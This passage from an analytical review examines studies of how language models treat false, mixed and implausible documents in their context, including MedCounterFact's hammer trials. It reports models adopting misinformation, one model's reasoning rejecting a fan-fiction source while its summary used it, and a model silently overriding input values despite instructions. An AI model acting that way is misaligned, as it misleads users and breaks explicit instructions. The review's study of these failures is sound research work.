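The near-total failure on the first task is partly due to the prompt. Ahdritz and Kleiman write that they explicitly told models to ignore the unreliable source, but the instruction in their appendix is milder: "evaluate the quality of sources and discard those that are less trustworthy". With only one relevant document, it is unclear what that document should be less trustworthy than. Asking about an agency that exists only in a story also suggests that the answer should come from the story. A fairer version might tell the model to answer only from sources with editorial review.

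The second task's scoring also needs care, because it counts "I don't know" as a failure. Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the task with real news articles, pairing Reuters reports with articles on the same events from unreliable outlets. They inserted a conflicting detail into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt or a watch brand. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 24 percent of these pairs and GPT-4o on 28.8 percent. But Gemini said "I don't know" 22 percent of the time, so it gave a wrong detail in only about 2 percent of cases, and the paper's label of "hallucination" doesn't fit most of its failures.

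When the researchers asked Gemini why it had abstained, it typically answered that the Reuters article was more trustworthy. Zhang, Jiang and Lu measured the same separation between what a model says about its sources and how it answers, although declining to name a shirt colour when two articles disagree is a fairly harmless example.

One summary shows a more serious failure. Early in its written reasoning, Gemini identified a document as fan fiction that should not count as a factual source. Later it suggested that the agency might run grants for local projects, an idea found only in the story. The finished summary named the story's invented "Climate Resilience Grant Program", hedged with "may". A tester who read only the early reasoning would have recorded that the model had rejected the source.

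Reddit was much harder to filter out than fan fiction. With Reddit as the second source, the models in the table included its fact in 57 to 91 percent of their summaries. Many readers would accept this, because Ahdritz and Kleiman themselves class Reddit as potentially trustworthy and nothing in the reliable document contradicted the fact. Their scoring rule also counts the fact wherever it appears, so it seems to penalise even a summary that openly attributes the fact to a Reddit user.

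### Warnings attached to the claim itself

A prompt can help a model most directly by saying that a particular claim is false. Mayne and colleagues included such notices in the invented stories they wrote for *Negation Neglect*. With those documents in its context, the model mostly recognised that the claims were false, and endorsed them 15.3 percent of the time.

Training the model further (fine-tuning it) on the same documents, warnings included, raised the rate from 2.5 to 88.6 percent. Fine-tuning it on the documents without the warnings raised the rate to 92.4 percent, so the warnings made little difference.

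The fine-tuned model answered the Olympics questions closed-book, with neither the story nor the notice in its context, so the 88.6 percent is not evidence that it accepts false documents placed there. The experiment shows that the model learned the claim from this training but did not reliably learn to associate the warning with it.

Two further experiments support that reading. When the documents denied the claim within the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", the fine-tuned model endorsed the two claims tested only 0 and 7 percent of the time. The failure therefore occurs when the warning is separate from the claim. In the other experiment, the researchers added training examples in which a smaller model denied that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. The model learned to predict the documents equally well while still denying the claim. Once the extra examples stopped, further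 training on the documents quickly brought the belief back. Mayne and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to treat such text as false, but that training tends to favour the solution in which it is true. They do not explain why.

The relevant figure for susceptibility in context is 15.3 percent, but it is a poor guide to how models treat ordinary negated sources. The documents carried explicit notices that they were false, which real false documents do not. Several of the claims were also outlandish, such as Queen Elizabeth II writing a graduate-level Python textbook, so the model might have rejected them without any notice. To measure the notice's effect, a tester would need to put the same documents in the context with and without it, preferably using believable claims.

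A general caution is much weaker than a notice about a specific claim. Despite such a caution, ChatGPT flagged an error in only about 8 percent of Chen and colleagues' English cases. The comparison with Mayne and colleagues is loose because Chen and colleagues tested a 2023 model on plausible falsehoods. The tasks also differ, since a model given a general caution still has to find the error itself.

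The fine-tuning result does matter to testers who publish their negated documents. The documents may end up in the training data of new models, and a label saying they are false may not stop those models from learning the claims. A model that had learned a foil this way would give it as its closed-book answer, so the question would drop out of the misleading rate.

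## Mixing true and false documents

All the abstracts in MedMeta's reversed condition were false, so a model could reject them only by using information from outside the context. If at least one document is true, a model can detect a contradiction without that information by comparing the documents. For example, if one passage gives Toronto as Canada's capital and another gives Ottawa, at least one must be wrong.

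To choose between the cities, a model that notices the contradiction still needs its own knowledge, some sign of which source is better, or a rule such as following the majority. Because the context also contains the true answer, a model that knows nothing about Canada can answer correctly by copying the true passage.

Mixed evidence is common in practice. Liu, Ning and colleagues found in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* that Google Search can return conflicting documents for as many as 25 percent of unambiguous questions.

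### What a mixed score can mean

Suppose a model knows the answers to a set of questions and reads three passages about each one. The false passages all support the same wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of questions that each of four simple strategies would answer correctly.

| Strategy | None false | One false | Two false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the passages | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
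| Follow the passages, but use own knowledge if they disagree | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Follow the majority | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy a passage at random | 100 | 67 | 33 | 0 |

A model's score on mixed sets of true and false passages doesn't predict its score when every passage is false, or the reverse. A model that ignores its passages and answers from knowledge scores the same on mixed sets as one that uses its knowledge only when passages disagree, but when every passage is false, the first scores 100 and the second scores zero. A model that follows the majority also scores zero when every passage is false, but it scores 100 points lower than the second model when two of three passages are false. Real models can show the same split. In the SMeL Test, o3 accepted fan fiction when it was the only source, but not when it conflicted with Britannica.

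It can even be reasonable to resist a mixed set and give in to an all-false one. Suppose that only two answers are possible, that each document is right 70 percent of the time, and that their errors are independent. Each document then shifts the odds by a factor of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. A model that is right 80 percent of the time starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of its own answer. After one document that agrees and two that disagree, the odds are still

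4 / 2.33 ≈ 1.7 to 1

in its favour. After three that disagree, they are

2.33³ / 4 ≈ 3.2 to 1

against it. If the two disagreeing documents in the mixed set are copies of each other, they should count once, and the odds return to 4 to 1. How many false documents a model should tolerate therefore depends on where they came from as well as how many there are.

### Replacing true passages one at a time

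In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B three passages per question, of which none, one, two or all were false. The true passages were short extracts from Wikipedia, and Llama wrote the false ones. Yigit-Sert instructed the models to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted. The 100 questions came from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Without passages, GPT-4o answered 74 of them correctly and Llama answered 49.

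The table gives the share of closed-book right answers that each model lost. Unlike the misleading rate, this share counts every answer that was no longer right, including hedges.

| False passages | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| One of three | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| Two of three | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| All three | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Most of the losses occurred without any false passage. GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 right answers after reading only true passages, and lost just three more with one false passage. Yigit-Sert suggests that the retrieved passages contained noise or incomplete evidence. Many probably didn't contain the answer, since a program picked them and cut each to three or four sentences.

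The table understates the harm, because GPT-4o's wrong answers were also more assertive with false passages. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of the wrong answers as 0 (hedged), 1 (neutral) or 2 (assertive), and the average was 1.607 points higher with three false passages than with three true ones. Because the scale runs from 0 to 2, the average was at most 0.393 with true passages and at least 1.607 with false ones. At least 17 of the 28 wrong answers with true passages were therefore hedged, compared with at most 8 of the 42 with false passages.

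GPT-4o's unhedged errors therefore rose from at most 11 to at least 34 out of 74. By the same reasoning, one false passage in three raised them to at least 19. The main measure mostly did not reflect this increase because it counts "the passages do not say" and a confident falsehood as the same failure.

Llama lost one more answer with two false passages than with three (the percentages fit a total of 48 questions, not 49), a difference too small to be evidence that mixed sets are harder. In one of the paper's examples, a model still answered that a sword is more useful than a pen in a physical fight when two passages were false, but switched to "pen" when three were. In another, two false passages were enough to change its answer for the number of neurons in the human brain from 86 billion to 97 billion.

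### One helpful document among harmful ones

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on health questions in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*. They used 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about other treatments, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Human assessors had already labelled web pages on each question as helpful or harmful. The team added misleading documents written by language models, and another model judged whether each response agreed with the medical consensus.

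They tested six models with one document at a time. These are the percentages of GPT-4.1's responses that agreed with the consensus when the question was worded neutrally.

| Document in the context | General health | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 86.3 |
| Helpful web page | 98.2 | 95.3 |
| Harmful web page | 37.7 | 70.3 |
| Most damaging kind of model-written document | 4.4 | 19.2 |

GPT-5 did no better with the most damaging documents on general health, scoring 2.6 percent. GPT-4.1 resisted false claims about COVID-19 much better than the other models, although its closed-book accuracy was about the same on both topics. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained models harder against pandemic misinformation. If so, a correct closed-book answer is weak evidence that a model will keep that answer when given false documents.

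The team then gave GPT-4.1 one helpful and one misleading document together. For general health questions worded to lean towards the truth, agreement was 1.7 percent with the most damaging kind of document alone. Agreement rose to 39.1 percent when a helpful document came before the misleading one and 45.0 percent when it came after. With another kind of model-written misleading document, agreement rose from 7.4 percent to 41.1 and 48.8 percent, respectively.

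Helpful evidence protects the model, as Amirshahi and colleagues conclude, but only partly. With the same wording and no documents, GPT-4.1 agreed with the consensus 92.5 percent of the time. If it had used that knowledge to settle the conflict between the two documents, it should have scored near 90 percent, but it scored no better than a model that picked one of them at random. Some of the responses that did not match the consensus may have reported that the evidence was mixed, which would be sensible.

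Larger sets gave more extreme results. With eight helpful passages and two misleading ones, GPT-4.1 reached 100 percent on general health questions worded neutrally or towards the truth. With eight of the most damaging passages and two helpful ones, it fell to 4.35 percent even with the favourable wording. (The reported percentages fit 23 questions, so this is probably a single right answer.)

The eight majority passages always came first, so the apparently strong effect of proportion can't be separated from an effect of order. The passages were also overlapping 512-word windows cut from longer documents, so eight of them could come from fewer than eight documents and repeat some of the same sentences.

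In a further test, a ranking model chose the ten best passages from the whole collection. About 94 percent of its choices for general health were model-written misinformation, and GPT-4.1 agreed with the consensus on 13 percent of neutral questions. However, model-written misinformation already made up about 77 percent of the collection before ranking, with six misleading model-written documents for every helpful one.

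### Whether repetition counts as evidence

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) examines what happens when several documents take the same side. Its dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power is considered renewable, and 15,058 paragraphs from the web arguing for one answer or the other.

On a sample of 200 questions, Naphade gave four models up to ten documents that all opposed their closed-book answers. In one condition the documents were different, and in the other they were paraphrases of a single document. All four models changed their answers more often after the paraphrases, by 6 to 12 percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, switched in 62.9 percent of cases with different documents and 69.8 percent with paraphrases. With only one or two documents, Llama switched more often in the different-documents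 condition, but as more were added, it came to switch more often with paraphrases.

Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more truthful after hearing it repeatedly. A simpler possible explanation is that the models read more text in the paraphrase condition. GroupQA has fewer than five documents per side for the average question, whereas a program can produce ten paraphrases of a single document. Restricting the sample to questions with plenty of documents would have avoided this problem, if Naphade did so. The different documents also vary in quality. One printed example, counted as evidence that diamond mining does not help development, is only a bibliography entry.

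The paper concludes that models follow cues such as repetition and position and do not evaluate the quality of evidence. The experiments support the first claim better than the second. Naphade had two models label each document as strong, medium or weak, but left the labels out of the experiments because they were too subjective. The experiments therefore don't show whether the models would have given a strong document more weight than several weak ones. Many of the questions also have no settled answer, so a model that changed its answer was influenced but did not necessarily make a mistake.

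The effect of repetition also depends on whether anything contradicts the repeated claim. When Naphade started from one document on each side, extra paraphrases had less influence. Different documents became more persuasive than paraphrases for Llama 3.1 70B, though some smaller models still favoured paraphrases. *Whose Facts Win?* used fictional entities to test repetition when sources conflict, and found that repeating a claim could reverse a model's preference for the more credible source. Prompting did not sufficiently correct this.

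Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, tested small models (1 to 12 billion parameters) without conflicting documents or prior knowledge. They asked about fictional events and supplied up to five documents that all supported the right answer. Exact copies and paraphrases did not significantly improve correctness. Documents from different genres, such as a news story and a blog post about the same event, improved it by 17 to 47 percent.

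These results are compatible if repetition mainly affects how a model chooses between conflicting claims. An extra copy of a claim can lead the model to accept it over a competing claim or over its own memory, but has little effect when nothing contradicts the claim. A tester who measures repetition without any conflict could easily conclude that it is harmless.

### One source that looks like four

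The number of documents depends partly on formatting, which can affect how much weight a model gives the same text. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented 160 words from one document either as a single record or as four records of 40 words. They measured the share of probability that four small open models assigned to the answer the text supported rather than the opposite answer. Splitting the text raised that share by 10 to 33 percentage points, although the words and their order stayed the same. Merging text from four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points.

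Longer prompts or extra headings could have caused this effect, so the researchers repeated the comparison with six slots and the same total length in both versions, changing only how many slots held text. The effect went in the same direction as before in all 16 comparisons.

Most RAG systems cut documents into passages before searching them. A long false article can therefore enter the context as several passages and gain more influence than a short true one. Testers should report how they divided their documents and should not describe four passages from one article as four sources.

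A model can't always tell which documents share an origin. Liu, Zhou and Wang prove that no method can reliably recover this from the text alone if the same text could have come from one source or from several. For example, two news reports might rest on the same press release without mentioning it. A test that expects a model to discount repetition is fair only if the documents contain some clue to their shared origin, such as identical wording or a credit to the same agency.

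*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a source's errors more often when those errors match wrong answers the models already find plausible. This could have affected Yigit-Sert's results for Llama 3.1 8B, because that model wrote the false passages it later read. The same model could look more robust if tested with arbitrary false answers, such as randomly chosen cities.

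### Noticing a conflict and resolving it

Models are fairly good at noticing contradictions when asked about them. In Naphade's tests, they detected conflicts between documents about 90 percent of the time. They were worse at explaining their own answers. Naphade removed each document in turn and measured the change to find which one had mattered most to Llama 3.1 70B's decision. When asked, the model named the right document for only 26 percent of questions. With about nine documents per question, guessing would succeed about 11 percent of the time.

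Resolving the contradiction is harder. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, built a dataset of 5,781 items with six kinds of conflict. The 1,004 misinformation items mix true and false evidence, with an average of between two and three pieces each. The table gives the percentage of these items that each model answered correctly, for five of the seven models tested.

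| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.5 |

These scores are low, but one printed item shows what a right answer can require. The model must decide whether activating the enzyme AMPK reduces established lung fibrosis in mice. It is given one statement that it does and two that it doesn't, all in the same scientific style and with no sources named. The right answer is yes, but a reader who doesn't already know this has no good reason to side with the single statement. Yang, Liu and colleagues do not compare the scores with closed-book answers, so a wrong answer could mean either that the model gave up something it knew or that it never knew the answer.

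They also argue that models represent conflicts internally even when they answer badly. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and these separated conflicting from consistent evidence well for most kinds of conflict. But they made the consistent version of each misinformation item by deleting the false statements, which also shortened it. A classifier could score well by detecting length, so the result is weak evidence that the model internally represents the contradiction.

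### Which document comes first

Document order has some effect in most of these studies, but the effect isn't consistent. Naphade found that Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5 percent more likely to keep its closed-book answer when the document supporting that answer came first. Yang, Liu and colleagues found a much larger advantage for the first document in summaries. When Llama 3.1 8B summarised documents about different people with the same name, the first document accounted for 69 percent of the measured influence on the summary. After they shuffled the documents, whichever came first still accounted for 59 percent.

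They then adjusted the model's activations during generation to make it use the evidence more evenly. Its accuracy on the misinformation items rose from 27.5 to 35.4 percent, which suggests that uneven use of the evidence caused some of the errors.

In every example Amirshahi and colleagues give from their health study, GPT-4.1 did 6 to 8 points better when the helpful document came second. They conclude from the overlap in most of the confidence intervals that order made little difference, but overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference of that size, particularly when both orders use the same questions. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a Waterloo thesis that extends the study to checking scientific claims and news rumours, reports that models were sensitive to document order.

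Since the direction of the order effect varies, a tester can't correct for it by assuming that the model always favours the first document. Running each set in every order is better, and is practical with two or three documents. Shuffling each set once, as Yigit-Sert did, keeps order from favouring either side on average but doesn't show how much order affects the results.

### Conditions that separate these effects

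Another limitation of Yigit-Sert's design is that each added false passage replaced a true one, so the results can't separate the harm done by the false passage from the loss of the true one. Filler passages, which cover the same topic without answering the question, avoid this problem while keeping the number of passages constant. In the table, T is a true passage, F a false one and N a filler.

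| Passages | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| T, N, N | Closed-book answer | The effect of reading documents at all |
| F, N, N | T, N, N | A false claim that nothing contradicts |
| T, F, N | F, N, N | The protection from one true document |
| T, F, and a second F written separately | T, F, N | The added weight of a second false source |
| T, F, and a copy of F | T, F, and a second F written separately | Whether the model discounts repetition |

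A model given F, N, N can flag a problem only if it learned the fact in training or detects something odd in the passage. With T, F, N, comparing the passages is enough. Testers should therefore report the rate of flagged problems separately for each condition, because averaging them would mix knowledge of the subject with careful reading.

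## Implausible evidence and what a correct response would be

Even when every document in its context is false and nothing contradicts them, a model can object if the claim is absurd enough, such as a trial finding that a hammer relieves earache. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested whether models object to such evidence. Their dataset, MedCounterFact, replaces the real treatments in trial reports with household objects and poisons, and the models mostly accepted the altered reports. Researchers disagree about whether that is a mistake, because many useful systems depend on models that follow their documents.

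### Replacing the treatment in real trials

Mo and colleagues started from MedEvidence, the benchmark described in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* Each question provides the randomised trials that an expert review relied on and asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. They kept the 203 questions with a definite answer, which have about two trials each on average.

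GPT-5-mini then replaced the treatment throughout the question and the trials and left everything else unchanged. It made four versions of each question:

- **Invented words:** for example "blirbex", which no model can know anything about
- **Unrelated medicines:** for example penicillin or insulin, usually in a trial for a condition they don't treat
- **Household objects:** for example a bowling ball or a SIM card
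- **Toxic substances:** for example mustard gas or heroin, some with the words "toxic dose" added

It refused to write three of the toxic versions, which leaves 809 items. These edits keep the trials' findings but change what they are about, whereas MedMeta's edits reversed the findings. Nobody has tested hammers for earache, so the dataset has no verified true answer to compare with the false one, and the misleading rate does not apply.

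The invented words are a control. New drugs often have names like "blirbex", so there is no particular reason to doubt a trial of blirbex. If a model responds the same way to a trial of a hammer, its response does not reflect prior knowledge about hammers.

Many of the edited trials also contradict themselves. One original trial tested plasma exchange, a way of filtering the blood, by giving each patient both the real procedure and a sham one in turn. The edited version replaces plasma exchange with a liver transplant and has patients relapse soon after it stops, even though a transplant can't stop after a few weeks. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a model with medical training, described the design as "a solid way to get unbiased results".

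### Four prompts and two measures

Each model answered under four prompts:

- **No evidence:** the question alone
- **Evidence:** the question and the trials
- **Sceptical:** the same, with instructions to question whether the claims are plausible and to lean towards "uncertain" if they are not
- **Expert:** the same as the evidence prompt, with the model cast as an experienced clinician who writes systematic reviews

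The possible answers were higher, lower, no difference and uncertain. In a second run the models answered in their own words, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the responses into the same four categories. It matched human readers on 65 of 70 responses.

The "uncertain" rate is the share of answers labeled "uncertain". The evidence-adherence rate is the share that match the experts' answer to the original question. A model that gives this answer to the edited question has answered as if the hammer were a real treatment, so Mo and colleagues stress that a higher rate is not necessarily better.

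The adherence rate does not measure how often a model endorsed an absurd treatment, because the experts' answer was "no difference" for 46 percent of the questions. A model that always gave that answer would have an adherence rate of 46 percent without reading anything. That answer is also often sensible, since a bowling ball should do no better than a placebo. Comparing a model's rate on the edited trials with its rate on the originals is more informative.

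### What the models answered

Mo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini, HuatuoGPT and six other open models with between 7 and 405 billion parameters. Without the trials in context, the models were more often uncertain about a substituted treatment than about the real one. With the trials, they followed the evidence about as often for substituted treatments as for real ones. Results were similar whether the substitute was a toxic substance, a household object or an invented word, and the expert prompt made no difference.

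The sceptical prompt raised the rate of "uncertain" answers, but the rate mostly stayed below 40 percent, and little of the caution was specific to the implausible trials. Under that prompt, every model's average "uncertain" rate was less than 13 percentage points higher for the substituted treatments than for the originals. The average includes the invented words, which need not raise suspicion. If it weights the four kinds of substitution equally and the invented words added nothing, the rate for the other three was still less than about 17 points higher on average. Larger models, reasoning models and the medical model were no more sensitive than the rest.

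The result under the sceptical prompt is the strongest in the paper, because that prompt included instructions for handling implausible evidence. The models' answers under the plain evidence prompt are easier to defend. The models were told to answer given the trials, and the questions themselves can begin with "Given these studies". The prompt's definition of "uncertain" covers imprecise or missing evidence, but not evidence that looks wrong. If a trial reports less pain in the hammer group, "higher pain relief" correctly describes its result. Under the sceptical prompt, the same answer means the model either ignored an instruction or did not recognise the hammer as implausible.

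The models also gave these answers confidently. In one of them, OLMo 3 7B Instruct, adding the trials moved almost all the probability onto a single label before the model had generated any text, leaving almost none on "uncertain". Claude found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 outputs.

Some errors come from the question rather than the documents. Given no trials and asked to compare the nerve agent sarin with support for managing one's own illness, GPT-5-mini made up trial findings and concluded that health improved equally in both groups. In another case it ignored the mustard gas in the question and answered about the HIV drug zidovudine. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier and most are small, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

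### Awareness in the written reasoning

A model might notice the problem while reasoning and still answer confidently. Claude sorted the reasoning into three levels of awareness. At the explicit level, one model wrote that cocaine "would not be used as part of an antiretroviral therapy regimen" and questioned the article's reliability. At the implicit level, another guessed that "SIM card" referred to some flat, possibly absorbable material. At the lowest level, a model planned to subtract the standard group's percentage from the "ladder" group's without commenting on the word "ladder".

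Explicit awareness mostly stayed below 20 percent without the trials and almost disappeared with them. For household objects, implicit awareness was often above 80 percent without the trials but dropped sharply with them. For toxic substances, up to 80 percent of the outputs showed no awareness when the models had trials to read.

These figures probably understate awareness a little, because Claude missed 5 of the 19 implicit cases in a hand-checked sample. The categories are also strict. When GPT-5-mini was asked, without being given evidence, whether heroin causes feeding problems, it wrote that opioids could plausibly do so but that it had no data, and answered "uncertain". Mo and colleagues classify this as showing no awareness because the model did not warn that heroin is an inappropriate treatment, though many readers would accept the answer.

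Models showed the most awareness when a household object replaced the treatment, but their "uncertain" rate rose little, seemingly because they explained the object away. In the edited earache trial, 7 percent of the children in the hammer group were still in pain after 48 hours, against 25 percent with a placebo. HuatuoGPT concluded that the hammer was "the clear winner". Qwen2.5 7B gave the same label but wrote "hammer (ibuprofen)". It had either worked out the original treatment from the rest of the text or found a trace of it that the edit had missed.

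Both answers count equally towards adherence, yet HuatuoGPT adopted the false claim and Qwen read through it to one that is probably true.

### The "toaster" experiment

Mo and colleagues also examined how Qwen2.5 7B represents one substituted word, "toaster", as it reads an edited trial. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They gave the model 50 household objects and 50 treatments, each on its own, and recorded its internal activations.
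2. They trained a simple classifier to tell objects from treatments using those activations. It was about 95 percent accurate.
3. They applied the classifier to each mention of "toaster" in the edited trial.

After about six mentions of the toaster, the classifier consistently labelled it a treatment. As a control, the researchers scattered the word "toaster" through random sentences from other trials. Its representation did not shift fully there, so medical vocabulary alone can't explain the change. The representation of the original treatment hardly moved after its second mention.

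Mo and colleagues may overstate the result when they interpret it as the evidence overwriting what the model knew about toasters. A model has to represent "toaster" as the name of a treatment to follow this text, and the experiment does not test whether it could still explain what a toaster is. The experiment also covers only one word in one small model, and its classifier was trained on words outside any context.

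### The two remedies

Mo and colleagues tried two ways of helping a model resist false evidence. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the text for implausible or dangerous claims, and the model received Gemini's warnings along with the trials. In the second, the model answered from its own knowledge, then answered again after seeing its first answer beside the trials.

Mo and colleagues tested both remedies on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each remedy increased awareness of the problem in the models' reasoning and slightly increased uncertainty, but the models still tended to accept the trials even when warned. They conclude that changing the context is not enough and that the solution probably lies in training.

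Two small models are weak evidence for that conclusion. The prompts also instructed the model to consider the warning, or its earlier answer, together with the trials, but gave no rule for resolving conflicts between them. In experiments by Zhang, Jiang and Lu, adding a rule for weighing sources had more effect on two Qwen models than restating facts about those sources. A prompt that required the answer "uncertain" whenever the inspector raised a serious objection might have worked better, and larger models might have made more use of the warnings.

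Training can help on related tasks. *MediEval* (2026) tests models on true and false medical statements about real patients. Its fine-tuning method, which penalises unsafe confusions more heavily than other errors, raised a model's score by 16.4 points and eliminated errors in which the model inverted the truth. Those results come from MediEval's own benchmark, so they don't show that the same training would help with MedCounterFact.

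### The case for following the documents

Mo and colleagues say they are not prescribing how models should respond to every counterfactual context, and that faithfulness to the context is usually desirable. But they argue that a model should perhaps question improbable evidence "as a healthcare provider would". Other researchers treat some of the same behaviour as a success.

The first is that documents may be newer than the model, as with this year's office-holders or trial results.

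Documents can also be private, such as a client's contract or a witness statement. A model has no parametric knowledge of these, so its general expectations are a poor reason to overrule them. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large models, makes a related case for legal work. It tests whether a model abstains when the case materials are incomplete and flags documents that contradict each other. Both tests come from *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025), which also has a third part with contexts that contradict common sense. *Thomson* leaves that part out, so it rewards a model for staying within the file and reporting conflicts, but not for accepting absurd claims.

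The third reason is that the user may know that the text is untrue. The full title of *FaithEval* asks whether a model can stay faithful to its context even if "the moon is made of marshmallows". A novelist or a teacher setting a logic exercise could reasonably want a model to do this. *HalluLens* (2025), a survey and benchmark of content that models make up, summarises the rationale as answering consistently with the given context even when the answer is inaccurate. It reports that models often relied on common sense instead.

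A model that corrects its input can also hide an error. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, asked nine open models to turn small sets of facts into sentences. Some of the facts were deliberately wrong, such as a date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain. Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620, despite instructions to preserve every value. For someone converting a database into text, this is a fault, because the database still contains 2013 and the text gives no sign of it.

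Such corrections were uncommon. On a faithfulness scale from 1 to 5, false inputs lowered the average score by only 0.05 when Kimi K3 was the judge. The drop was 0.18 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose scores matched those of human readers less closely. Telling the models to treat the input as authoritative barely changed the scores.

### When keeping the right answer counts as a failure

Like Longpre and colleagues in 2021, some recent researchers want the model to follow the edited document. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (a different team from that of *Illusions of Confidence*), asked questions about scientific papers, then edited the fact in the paper that determined the answer. They measured what they call evidence bypass:

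bypass = (answers right with the original paper and unchanged with the edited one) / (answers right with the original paper)

This closely resembles the retention rate R / K, except that the first answer comes from reading the original document instead of from a closed-book question. But Xu and colleagues consider a high figure bad, because someone who asks which score a paper reports wants the score in that paper.

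In distillation, a small model writes answers and a larger one corrects it word by word. This training raised the small model's accuracy on the original papers from 49.0 to 52.4 percent, but bypass also rose, from 20.1 to 35.8 percent. Bypass rose most on questions where the model had favoured the original answer before training.

This might count as improved resistance on a negated-source test, but another measurement suggests that the model had simply become less attentive to the document. In cases where the researchers had deleted the evidence, so that the right response was to abstain, the share of correct abstentions fell from 22.0 to 14.4 percent. A model that was judging its evidence more carefully should have abstained more often. Testers can also delete the evidence to check whether a model is sceptical or just inattentive.

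*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) includes this control in its definition of faithfulness. A faithful model answers when the context contains enough evidence and abstains when it does not. A model that answers correctly without that evidence may have relied on memory. Under this definition, the model should answer in the hammer trial, because the context contains all the evidence needed and the definition does not require the evidence to be believable.

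Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* that making models more factual can make them less faithful to their context.

### Search-native pretraining

The clearest recent example of rewarding deference is a method for teaching models to search. Developers usually add search after pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026) instead inserted search queries and their results into the pretraining documents. The model learned to write the queries and use the results to continue the document, but not to reproduce the results. The researchers trained models of up to 3.3 billion parameters and compared them with conventional models that used about the same amount of computation.

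They then tested 1,000 facts from the training documents. For Albert Einstein's birth year, for example, they edited the evidence to support 1889 instead of 1879. They measured how strongly the model preferred the original value:

margin = log P(original) − log P(false)

A positive margin means the model favours the true value over the false one. The margins are averages, measured after both kinds of model had further training on conversations that included searches.

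| Parameters | Conventional, no evidence | Search-trained, no evidence | Conventional, false evidence | Search-trained, false evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.17 | 0.12 | −1.07 | −1.46 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.25 | 0.21 | −0.82 | −1.47 |
| 3.3 billion | 0.38 | 0.30 | −0.57 | −0.93 |

Assuming natural logarithms, the 1.4-billion-parameter search-trained model typically favoured the false value by e^1.47, or about 4.3 to 1, while the conventional model favoured it by about 2.3 to 1. A negated-source test would rank the conventional model higher, but Ponkshe and colleagues consider the larger shift an advantage because it shows that the model updates its answers to match what it retrieves.

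The argument that a model should usually rely on its search results is a good one for models this small, because they answer few questions correctly without searching. Without evidence, the same search-trained model favoured the true value by only about 1.2 to 1. On eight sets of questions, it answered 8.1 percent correctly without searching and 35.4 percent with a web search. The argument would be much weaker for a large model that could already state correctly when Einstein was born.

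The difference also depends on the later training. Before that training, the two 1.4-billion-parameter models responded almost identically to false evidence, and at 3.3 billion parameters the conventional model shifted further than the search-trained one.

Using evidence more did not make the models better at rejecting false assumptions. Both kinds did very poorly on questions with a false premise. The search-trained models got 2 to 3 percent right after the later training, and the conventional ones got 6 to 7 percent. These percentages are consistent with a set of 124 questions, so the gap is only three to five answers at each model size and may be chance.

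### How far a trial should move a reader

A clinician's doubt about the hammer can be put in numbers. Suppose that a trial detects a real effect 80 percent of the time and reports a false one 5 percent of the time, which are conventional targets. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the treatment works by

0.80 / 0.05 = 16

The starting odds in this table are invented, but the contrast between the rows would survive most reasonable choices.

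| Treatment | Odds before | After one positive trial | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising new drug | 1 to 4 | 4 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| Medicine for another condition | 1 to 100 | 1 to 6 | 2.6 to 1 |
| Hammer | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 62,500 | 1 to 3,900 |

After two trials, the new drug very likely works, and the unrelated medicine more likely than not does too. The hammer is still almost as unlikely to work as before, and a mix-up in the text is a far better explanation for the result. Accepting the evidence is therefore reasonable for MedCounterFact's invented words, defensible for many of its unrelated medicines, and unreasonable for its household objects.

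The toxic substances are ambiguous because some are also medicines. Arsenic trioxide treats one type of leukaemia, and British doctors prescribe heroin, under the name diamorphine, for severe pain. The "toxic dose" label removes the ambiguity where it appears, but the printed heroin question doesn't include that label.

### One trial and three requests

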